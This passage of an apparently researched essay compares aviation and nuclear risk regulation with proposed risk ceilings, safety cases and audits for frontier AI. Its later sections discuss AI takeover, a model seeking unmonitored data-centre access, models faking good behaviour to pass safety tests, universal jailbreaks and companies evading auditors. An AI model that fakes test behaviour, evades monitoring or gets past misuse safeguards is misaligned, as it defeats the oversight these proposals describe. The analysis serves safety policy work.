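Boeing chose that class because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the false warnings that a failed sensor would also set off. Those warnings distracted and confused both crews. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had known since 2012 that the failure could be catastrophic, because a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees, rather than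 0.6, without thoroughly reassessing the class.

The requirements depend on that classification. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have barred it from relying on one sensor, and the numerical limit would have been 10,000 times as strict. The fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft and had been in service for less than two years, so at 3,300 hours per aircraft per year it had flown at most about 2.6 million hours. The limit for a major failure would have allowed 26 unintended activations in that time. MCAS activated wrongly on three known flights, so it may well have met Boeing's target.

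The FAA was supposed to catch such errors, but American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, while Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. FAA officials didn't fully understand how powerful MCAS had become, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

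Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle gets too steep. In 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over delegated work. The FAA implemented part of that law in its 2024 guidance, which emphasises clearly documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. Manufacturers may still assume that a crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. But they should first check those assumptions with pilots and other specialists, and complex cases may require simulator or flight tests.

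### What the method takes for granted

Every level of DO-178C assumes that a correct written specification exists. Holloway and Graydon point out that the standard's objectives ensure only that software meets its requirements. A manufacturer could satisfy all 71 objectives and still produce software that correctly implements a dangerous design, as Boeing's engineers came close to doing with MCAS. A correct specification would be hard to write for an AI model, because its developers train its behaviour instead of specifying it line by line.

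The manufacturer must also know what can go wrong, because it can't assign a class or a probability to a failure condition that nobody has thought of. Aircraft engineers have a century of accidents to learn from, and an airliner has a limited number of functions that can fail. The FAA also wants engineers to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage.

Past experience is useful only if designs change slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers build trust in a machine by altering a few parts of a proven design and testing them thoroughly. A small edit to software can change its behaviour in unexpected ways, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it must at least assess whether the old safety analysis still applies. Under that rule, Boeing needed to reassess MCAS each time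 it made the system stronger.

Finally, someone other than the manufacturer has to check the classification. It determines most of the cost of certification, and it depends on engineering judgement that an outsider can't verify by counting objectives. A regulator therefore needs engineers who understand the design well enough to disagree with the company, and the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground until the company has answered them.

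## Nuclear power: safety goals and the duty to reduce risk further

An aircraft manufacturer must meet the limits on failure regardless of cost. Nuclear regulators also put numbers on acceptable risk, but they add a rule for how much more an operator must spend on safety once its reactor is reasonably safe.

### The American goals of 1986

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian reactors in the United States. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), early regulators required several layers of protection and judged that the public faced no "undue risk", but nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC settled on its goals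 in August 1986.

In words, the goals are that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and that its risks to society should be no worse than those of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC gauges them with two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
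- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Later guidance for new reactor designs expresses these as yearly probabilities of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death. The NRC chose 0.1 percent because it expected that so small an added risk would not especially concern people living near the plant. This approach avoids putting a price on a life, but it doesn't account for how many people are at risk. The cancer objective is the same for a plant with 1,000 neighbours as for one with 100,000, although it would allow one expected death every 500 years at the first and one every five years at the second.

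Engineers need targets for the plant itself, so the NRC added two. Since 1990 it has used a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly. In 1997 its staff proposed 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. A plant that meets this second target also meets the objective for prompt deaths, as long as a release would kill no more than 5 percent of the people within a mile.

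The 1986 policy had suggested a stricter figure of 1 in a million for a "large release", but didn't define the term. NRC staff worked on a definition for years but gave up in 1993 after finding that any version would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent.

The NRC uses these numbers to judge whether its regulations are good enough. Operators have to follow the regulations, but the numbers themselves are not licence conditions. If the NRC wants an existing plant to do more than the legal minimum of "adequate protection" requires, it must show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost.

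### Calculating the chance of a core melt

Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance by watching one reactor. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail for each one to become serious, and multiply the probabilities. An event tree sets out the steps. Here is one branch with invented numbers:

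| Step | Chance | Yearly chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 1 in 20 a year | 1 in 20 |
| Both emergency diesel generators fail | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Nobody restores power before the batteries run down, and the core melts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 |
| The containment building fails early, and radioactive material escapes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |

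If any safeguard works, the accident follows a different branch and is less severe. A full assessment adds up thousands of branches, covering events such as burst pipes, fires and earthquakes. The method works because pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, even though whole reactors rarely fail. AI developers have no comparable failure records for the parts of a model.

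Small assumptions about shared causes of failure can affect the estimated risk more than the quality of the equipment does. The 1 in 2,500 in the table assumes that each generator fails one time in 50 and that the failures are independent. If a tenth of the failures instead came from something that would stop both generators, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both would be about 1 in 430. The chance of a core melt would rise almost sixfold, to about 1 in 86,000 a year.

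The NRC's advisers warned in 1987 that the method suffered from "inevitable incompleteness in analysis". They also pointed out that it mostly describes a plant's design and includes little about how well people run it.

### Britain's "reasonably practicable"

British operators must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase's legal meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a fall of rock on an underground roadway. The Coal Board lost after arguing that supporting all its roadways would cost too much. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the judgment. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

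*Edwards* is stricter than Hand's formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. A mine owner has to take the precaution even if it costs somewhat more, unless the owner proves that the cost is excessive.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* divides risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if those who create it have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

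*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton 2025), a report for the British government, describes how the nuclear industry usually judges whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. At the upper end of the scale, an operator can refuse a precaution only if it costs ten times what it is worth. At the lower end, the factor falls to one.

Suppose a serious accident at a plant would cause £20 billion of harm, and an extra cooling pump would cut the yearly chance of one from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over the plant's remaining 30 years, the pump would prevent an expected loss of £6 million. It costs £30 million. Using an illustrative factor of three for the middle of the range:

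| Plant's overall risk | Disproportion factor | Most the operator must spend | Must it buy the pump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the intolerable limit | 10 | £60 million | Yes |
| In the middle | 3 | £18 million | No |
| Near the broadly acceptable level | 1 | £6 million | No |

The disproportion factor makes the operator of a dangerous plant spend more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. The extra spending looks wasteful if the estimated probabilities are right, but if the true danger is five times the estimate, the pump prevents £30 million of harm and covers its cost. The factor therefore also provides a margin for error in the risk estimates, which would be worth having wherever the probabilities are mostly guesswork.

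Few operators do this calculation. Fingleton found that most ALARP arguments are qualitative and rely on "relevant good practice", meaning the field's accepted methods. Operators tend to treat these methods as compulsory, so each new plant's precautions can become the minimum for the next one, even if the risk hasn't changed.

### Ten core melts

Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damage events in more than 19,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) up to the end of 2021, or one per 1,900. If about 440 reactors have run since then without another such event, the total is now around 21,000 reactor-years and the rate is one per 2,100.

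This is nearly five times the American benchmark. If every reactor had exactly met that benchmark, the expected number of such events by now would have been about two, and the chance of ten or more would have been about 1 in 14,000. The Rasmussen report, an American study from the 1970s, put the chance of a core melt at around 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, according to the textbook *Nuclear Safety*. That rate would imply one event by now rather than ten.

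The comparison is a bit unfair, because most of the ten happened in early designs, many of them outside the United States and before the NRC had a benchmark. By most counts, Fukushima is the only one since 1990, in roughly 16,000 reactor-years. The benchmark is a rate per reactor, and three reactors melted there, so the rate since 1990 is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or twice the benchmark. If Fukushima is counted as a single event, the rate is within the benchmark. The record supports the view that reactors have become safer, but it is too short to show that they meet the benchmark.

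The makers of newer reactors claim much lower figures. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites one core-damage event in 1.6 million years for Areva's EPR and one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000. The physicist M.V. Ramana calls such estimates misleading. Accidents at old plants can't refute a figure for a new design, but figures this low are hard to believe because the analysts may have overlooked a hazard. If there is a 1 percent chance that they missed one that would melt the core once in 1,000 years, that adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, which is 16 times the total claimed for the EPR.

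Regulators can't replace the calculations with the historical record, because engineers can't use an average over sixty years of reactors to decide which pump to improve. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) examined the question for the NRC after Fukushima and described risk assessment as an important support for decisions. It is better at finding a plant's weak points than at proving the plant is safe.

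### What Fukushima's safeguards had in common

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which was designed for waves of less than six metres. The water flooded nearly all the generators, along with switchgear and many of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted over the following days.

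In the event tree above, the chances of losing the grid, losing the generators and failing to restore power multiply to 1 in 500,000. A great tsunami and the earthquake behind it can cause all three at once. If they struck once in 1,000 years, they would raise the chance of a core melt to at least 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the American benchmark, however reliable each generator was. At Fukushima Daiichi, a different kind of backup in a different place gave more protection than another dozen of the same kind would have. Only one of the plant's 13 generators survived. It was air-cooled and stood in a separate building, and it kept two of the reactors from melting.

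In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there, but it hadn't raised its defences by 2011. An assessment can leave out a danger because nobody has thought of it, or because the people responsible aren't convinced enough of it to pay for protection.

Fukushima also exposed a gap in the American goals, which cover only deaths. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. A disaster like this would barely count against the goals. After Fukushima, the NRC again considered the economic damage from accidents, and in 2013 it decided to update its cost-benefit guidance but not to treat economic losses as equivalent to public health and safety.

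### Does a quarter of a reactor's cost go to safety?

The proposal that AI developers should devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time they reach a set level of capability relies on a claim that safety makes up 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost. That range is hard to trace to any builder's accounts, which list concrete, turbines, wages and interest. Much of this spending serves several purposes. An emergency generator is clearly a safety cost, but a containment building, which exists mainly for safety, also supports equipment and keeps the weather out. Inspecting every weld makes the plant both safer and more reliable. The safety share could be well below 20 percent or well above 30, depending on how such items are divided.

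There is better evidence on why reactors became more expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues (*Joule*, 2020) analysed five decades of American data and found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Over half of the rise in plant costs from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. These findings don't establish what share of the increase was due to safety.

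Even if the 25 percent figure were reliable, it would be a weak argument for devoting the same share of compute to safety. The NRC set goals for risk and rules for design, but it never told anyone to spend a quarter of a plant's cost on safety. The share is whatever it cost to meet those goals and rules. Suppose one reactor costs £10 billion, including £2.5 billion for safety equipment, and has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a core melt. Another costs £8 billion and cools itself without pumps, so it needs only £1 billion of safety equipment and has a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance. The second plant is safer, even though safety equipment makes up 12.5 percent of its cost, compared with 25 percent for the first.

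The two percentages also measure different things. A reactor's safety equipment protects a plant whose physics engineers understand well, so the closest AI equivalent would be safeguards on a finished model, such as filters against misuse. But most of the compute in question would go to research on unsolved problems. Capital cost also leaves out the guards, inspectors and operators who keep a reactor safe for decades. Nuclear power shows that an industry can spend heavily on safety and still build reactors, but the 25 percent figure doesn't follow from that.

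### The cost of too much caution

Many people in the industry think it already spends too much. Fingleton reports that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blames regulation for much of its decline. The best examples concern tiny doses of radiation. British regulators took the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and combined it with the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percent to a person's chance of fatal cancer:

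0.000001 / 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The target is officially a guide to when inspectors should stop asking for further improvements, but Fingleton found that operators and regulators treat it as a level to achieve. A person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports the industry's complaint of a "double standard", since nobody regulates the dose from a flight.

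For one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that cut the radiation dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If the limit in question is the one for the public, 1 millisievert a year, the filters would lower a neighbour's risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million for each year of operation. At roughly £2 million a life, that reduction is worth a penny per person per year, too little to justify much spending under any sensible disproportion factor.

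The more serious charge is that excessive caution kills people. If safety rules make reactors too expensive, power companies burn more coal. In 1980 the NRC's advisers used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. A large reactor produces about 8 billion a year, so replacing it with coal would kill 8 to 160 people annually. Core melts have occurred at a rate of one per 2,100 reactor-years. Even if each killed 10,000 people, the reactor would cause only about five deaths a year, and most of the ten melts killed few or none. On these figures, a rule that stops a reactor and keeps a coal plant running causes more deaths than it prevents, even if it prevents every accident.

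The argument is weakest in assuming that the rules stopped the reactor and that coal replaced it. A modern gas plant pollutes the air much less than a coal plant, and a wind farm hardly pollutes it at all. Accidents have also done the industry great harm. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) notes that nuclear development slowed dramatically around the world after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so a rule that had prevented either accident might have led to more reactors. The clearest evidence that losing nuclear power can kill people comes from plant closures. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha found that when Germany shut roughly half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima, coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, and extra deaths from air pollution made up most of the cost to society. But this doesn't show how many reactors strict regulation has prevented.

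The complaint is also consistent with what went wrong at Fukushima. An industry can spend millions on filters that save almost no lives and still leave its generators where a tsunami can flood them. No one could detect either mistake from the industry's total safety spending.

### Rewriting the duty to go further

Both countries are now changing their rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP for radiation. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the dose limits would stay and that facilities would have to take more precautions as workers' doses approached them. The NRC's chairman said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old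 radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey called the old principle a fair idea that in practice had forced companies into ever stricter measures.

The change would make it easier for a company to know when it has done enough. But once an operator is safely below a fixed limit, the limit gives it no reason to take further cheap precautions, which the vaguer duty was meant to require. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, also object to the motive. They argue that governments are loosening nuclear rules to power AI data centres, and that this exposes the public to more radiation without a proven benefit.

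Britain plans to keep the duty and clarify it. Seventy-seven years after *Edwards*, British operators still have no legal definition of "grossly disproportionate". The courts disagree about the test, and in 2011 Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Fingleton wanted to replace it with plain proportionality. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and to have experts define tolerable and broadly acceptable risk for the nuclear industry by June 2026. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

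## Risk ceilings and safety cases proposed for frontier AI

Researchers have proposed numerical limits on the risk from frontier AI before anyone has a proven way to calculate that risk. By contrast, engineers had been calculating the risk of reactors for about a decade when American nuclear regulators settled on numerical safety goals in 1986. One of the most specific limits proposed for AI is a risk ceiling, a maximum permitted probability of a stated harm over a stated period. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government could require every frontier developer to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month.

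### How the 1 percent ceiling would work

The government would choose several outside risk assessors and give them the same access to each company's systems as an employee has. Each assessor would estimate how much risk the company will create over a specific future period. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody could correct an irreversible AI takeover afterwards. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

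The 1 percent comes from the worked example that Gan's model drew on, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. The assessors in the example think that safety cases and a ceiling could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1 percent risk, the total is

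1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

which is close to the target. Going at full speed corresponds to about 2.5 percent per company per month, so the ceiling would remove roughly three fifths of the monthly risk. The 1 percent is an average. The group expects the early months to be less dangerous, so the legal maximum for any single month would be higher.

The calculation uses the full-speed period of 18 months, but companies would probably meet the ceiling partly by slowing down. If that added a year, three companies at 1 percent a month would run a total risk of 60 percent. Two more companies at the frontier would raise the total as much as the extra year. To hold it at 40 percent in either case, the government would have to lower the ceiling to 0.57 percent a month. It could instead give each of the three companies a fixed allowance of about 16 percent for the whole period, however long it lasted.

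The total also depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. If a flaw in shared training methods would cause either all three companies to lose control or none of them, the total risk over 18 months at the ceiling would be only 17 percent.

### Why the ceiling is so high

The AI Futures Project's threshold of one percent a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour. That is some 14,000 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure, which is 1 in a billion per flight hour. The project itself makes the comparison with aviation and calls its threshold "enormously high".

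However, the aviation limit applies to one kind of failure on one aircraft in flight, while the AI ceiling applies to everything a company does, day and night. Airliners flew about 80 million hours in 2024. If every airliner had 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, aircraft systems would cause a crash somewhere in the world about once every 1,100 hours. A company at the AI ceiling would cause a takeover only about once every 73,000 hours.

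The comparison reverses once it includes the size of the loss. Eight such crashes a year, with 200 deaths each, would kill 1,600 people. A takeover might leave people alive but permanently powerless. If it killed everyone, a 1 percent monthly risk from each company would mean about 80 million expected deaths per company each month. At $10 million a life, the expected loss of American lives alone would be worth $33 trillion a month, more than the country produces in a year.

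The group argues that getting the risk down to even 1 percent, a level it doesn't claim is acceptable, might be extremely hard when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. A company might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. It would also need internal rules strong enough to convince an assessor that managers would follow those plans.

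The ceiling also assumes that the United States acts alone. The group would tighten it if China regulated its developers too, and relax it if China sped up. The 1 percent figure is therefore based on how much safety seems achievable in a race, whereas the American nuclear goals started from a risk small enough not to concern a plant's neighbours. A developer whose risk was 0.9 percent a month would comply with the ceiling, but few people would call its care commensurate with the stakes.

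### Ceilings compared with compute floors

The group considers a well-run ceiling better than its own proposal for minimum shares of compute, because a company could comply by making its models safer as well as by slowing down. For example, it could use a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient, or avoid training methods that make a model's written reasoning harder to trust. Rivals would have reason to agree on such methods, since that would lower every company's measured risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move ahead and use its more capable models for safety research.

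But a monthly estimate misses some dangers. If a foreign government steals a company's new model and misuses it a year later, little of that harm may show up in this month's figure. The ceiling also gives companies little reason to fund research that might solve a problem in three years, because that research doesn't lower next month's risk.

Companies would try to persuade the assessors that their models were safe, and a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor applies to every company equally, and auditors can catch a false report more easily. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run project separate the team that estimates the probability of catastrophe from the people managing the risk, which would offer partial protection.

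The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project mentions an early sign, a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre, and a late sign, more than a billion people being dead. The late sign is easier to recognise, but by then governments may have lost the power to intervene.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a broader complaint about vagueness. Risk analysts often calculate risk by multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Benthall objects that "AI" is too imprecise to be a hazard, and asks which outcomes count as similarly bad to extinction. The complaint applies well to personal estimates, such as an Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10 percent in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*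 (2026). It applies less to a ceiling that specifies an event and a period, although the AI Futures Project has not yet settled on the event.

### Much stricter limits

Stuart Russell argues that if a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). If three companies each created a 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk would be about 30 percent a year, which is 30 million times the looser of Russell's limits.

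Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If he had started from that benchmark and required extinction to be 10 to 100 times less likely, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But a factor of 100 is very small given how much worse extinction would be than a meltdown, so the case for a very strict limit still holds after this correction. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, and keeping expected deaths equal would require a limit of 1 in 8 billion.

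Russell's conclusion that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous" is harder to reproduce. It implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Whitworth reports that the heads of AI companies estimate the risk at 10 to 25 percent, which would match Russell's figure only if he spread it over a century or more.

Developers object that they can't make such confident statements about their models. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) answered that this is a consequence of the technology they chose. He imagined an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. When the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, the regulator told the breeders to come back with proof of safety. The breeders instead lobbied Congress to remove the rules, much as Russell thinks AI companies are trying to avoid regulation. He wants developers to build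 AI from parts that engineers can analyse, as they do with aircraft and reactors.

This is a good answer to the claim that regulators must accept whatever evidence developers can supply, but the alternative isn't available yet. Russell admitted in 2024 that his own approach was some distance from replacing chatbots. Until an alternative is available, a limit of 1 in 100 million would amount to a ban on advanced AI. Russell accepts such a ban for the most powerful systems. In 2025 he signed a letter that called for a ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

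### Limits that inform a decision

Russell told NDTV in 2026 that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain why the choice of types matters. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which allows about the same total risk because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. An AI limit for biological attacks alone should likewise be stricter than one for every catastrophe combined.

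Many regulators in other industries limit a person's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on industry and country. For AI, regulators would also have to choose a baseline for measuring a model's risk. If a company may count only the risk its model adds beyond that of competitors' expected releases, each company can use the others to excuse its own recklessness.

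Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to set risk limits, because a company that picks its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also help a company divide its safety effort between cyberattacks and biological weapons. But they conclude that risk estimates are too unreliable for release decisions to depend on a limit alone.

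They would instead use the limit to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack. Analysts would estimate how much help a model could give an attacker before the chance rose that far. The company would then test for that level of ability, which is easier to measure than risk. If a direct estimate of risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop.

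A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor can skew the overall estimate. The same method would help the AI Futures Project's scheme, which is similar to theirs in that its ceiling would become binding only after a period of preparation. The remaining difference is whether an unreliable estimate should be able to stop a company. With a possible loss this large, the answer shouldn't depend only on how unreliable the estimate is. It should also take into account that a limit that only informs decisions leaves the final choice to a developer that gains from going ahead.

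### How a safety case is built

In a safety case, the developer starts with a broad claim, such as that a model won't cause a catastrophe in a given use, and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

The simplest AI safety cases argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this argument to cyberattacks. A developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, turns them into test tasks and tries to show that the model can't do them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues expected such arguments to become less central in the long run. Once a model can do the dangerous tasks, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the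 harm.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument of this second sort for an imaginary AI assistant. The assistant could help someone with little expertise and less than $30,000 to cause large-scale harm. Its safeguards include training it to refuse harmful requests, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The developer pays a red team to play the attackers and measures how long its members take to get harmful requests answered.

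A simple risk model turns those hours into expected harm:

added risk = a × D × (p₁ − p₀)

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is p₁ with the protected assistant and p₀ without any assistant. Safeguards lower p₁ by slowing attackers down. If an attack takes 100 days with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes another 200, most novices will give up before they succeed.

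Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success would kill 10,000 people. Without the assistant, 1 attempt in 100,000 succeeds, which gives two expected deaths a year. An assistant without safeguards raises the chance of success to 1 in 1,000, which gives 200 expected deaths. If safeguards lower the chance to 2 in 100,000, expected deaths fall to four, two more than without the assistant. The developer compares those two additional deaths with a threshold it set in advance.

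### One safety case, claim by claim

The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain class of harm above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues support it with these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The developer will fix the problem within a month if risk approaches the threshold | The developer's written policy |
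| The test requests resemble what real attackers would ask | Experts' judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in real use | A comparison of the two set-ups |
| The red team is more skilled and motivated than novices | Hiring for skill, large rewards for success, no shares in the company |
| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in real use | An argument that faking is unlikely |
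| The risk model errs on the side of caution, even if the safeguards suddenly fail | Experts' judgement of the model and of simulations |
| The estimated risk for the coming month is below the threshold | The result of the risk model |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's policy, and the lack of outsiders able and willing to remove them |

The simulations model a universal jailbreak, which gets any harmful request past the safeguards. In the example, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to carry out their attacks. A developer that responded within one month would therefore be fast enough. If an attack took only days, a month would be too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

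Writing the argument out makes its weak points easy to find. Much of the evidence is expert judgement, and two of the claims depend on the developer keeping its promises. If each of the nine claims independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, there would be a 63 percent chance that all nine were true. One false claim wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster, but the developer could no longer rely on the conclusion.

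The claim about behaviour in tests will probably hold up least well as models improve. Clymer and colleagues argued that a misaligned model would be unlikely to want to help novices cause mass harm, and that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The argument about motives may still hold, but the argument about ability was based on models in 2025, so a developer would have to establish it again for every stronger model.

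How much this matters depends on the limit. Suppose a developer made a similar argument about takeover, with a 1 percent chance that its model was faking good behaviour. If a faking model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over within a year, that would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. That is trivial under a ceiling of 1 percent a month but 1,000 times Russell's looser limit. A company relying largely on expert judgement might be able to show that it meets the 1 percent ceiling, but it can't show that it meets Russell's limit.

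Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Developers can choose cautious values for these inputs, but if they do so for every input, the model will keep producing false alarms and people will stop trusting it.

### Grading how far to trust an audit

A developer's safety case also needs an outside check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

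| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through its ordinary interface, some private information, key staff | Hidden abilities, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, compute records, safety cases, past incidents | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
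| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that managers had followed the release procedure. At AAL-4, which borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, the auditor would assume that a well-resourced company or government is trying to cheat. An agreement between the United States and China might require AAL-4.

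Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if investment began quickly, but they were uncertain about both dates. Cost is a minor obstacle, since an audit at $5 million a year would be about 0.05 percent of what Anthropic spent in 2025. It will be harder to train enough auditors, protect trade secrets and build monitoring tools that don't exist yet.

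An AAL describes how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditors. Aviation's similarly named design assurance levels depend instead on how bad a failure would be. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company was running a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each month. A regulator would therefore need a rule linking severity to the required AAL, most of which Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open.

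### Whether engineering methods carry over

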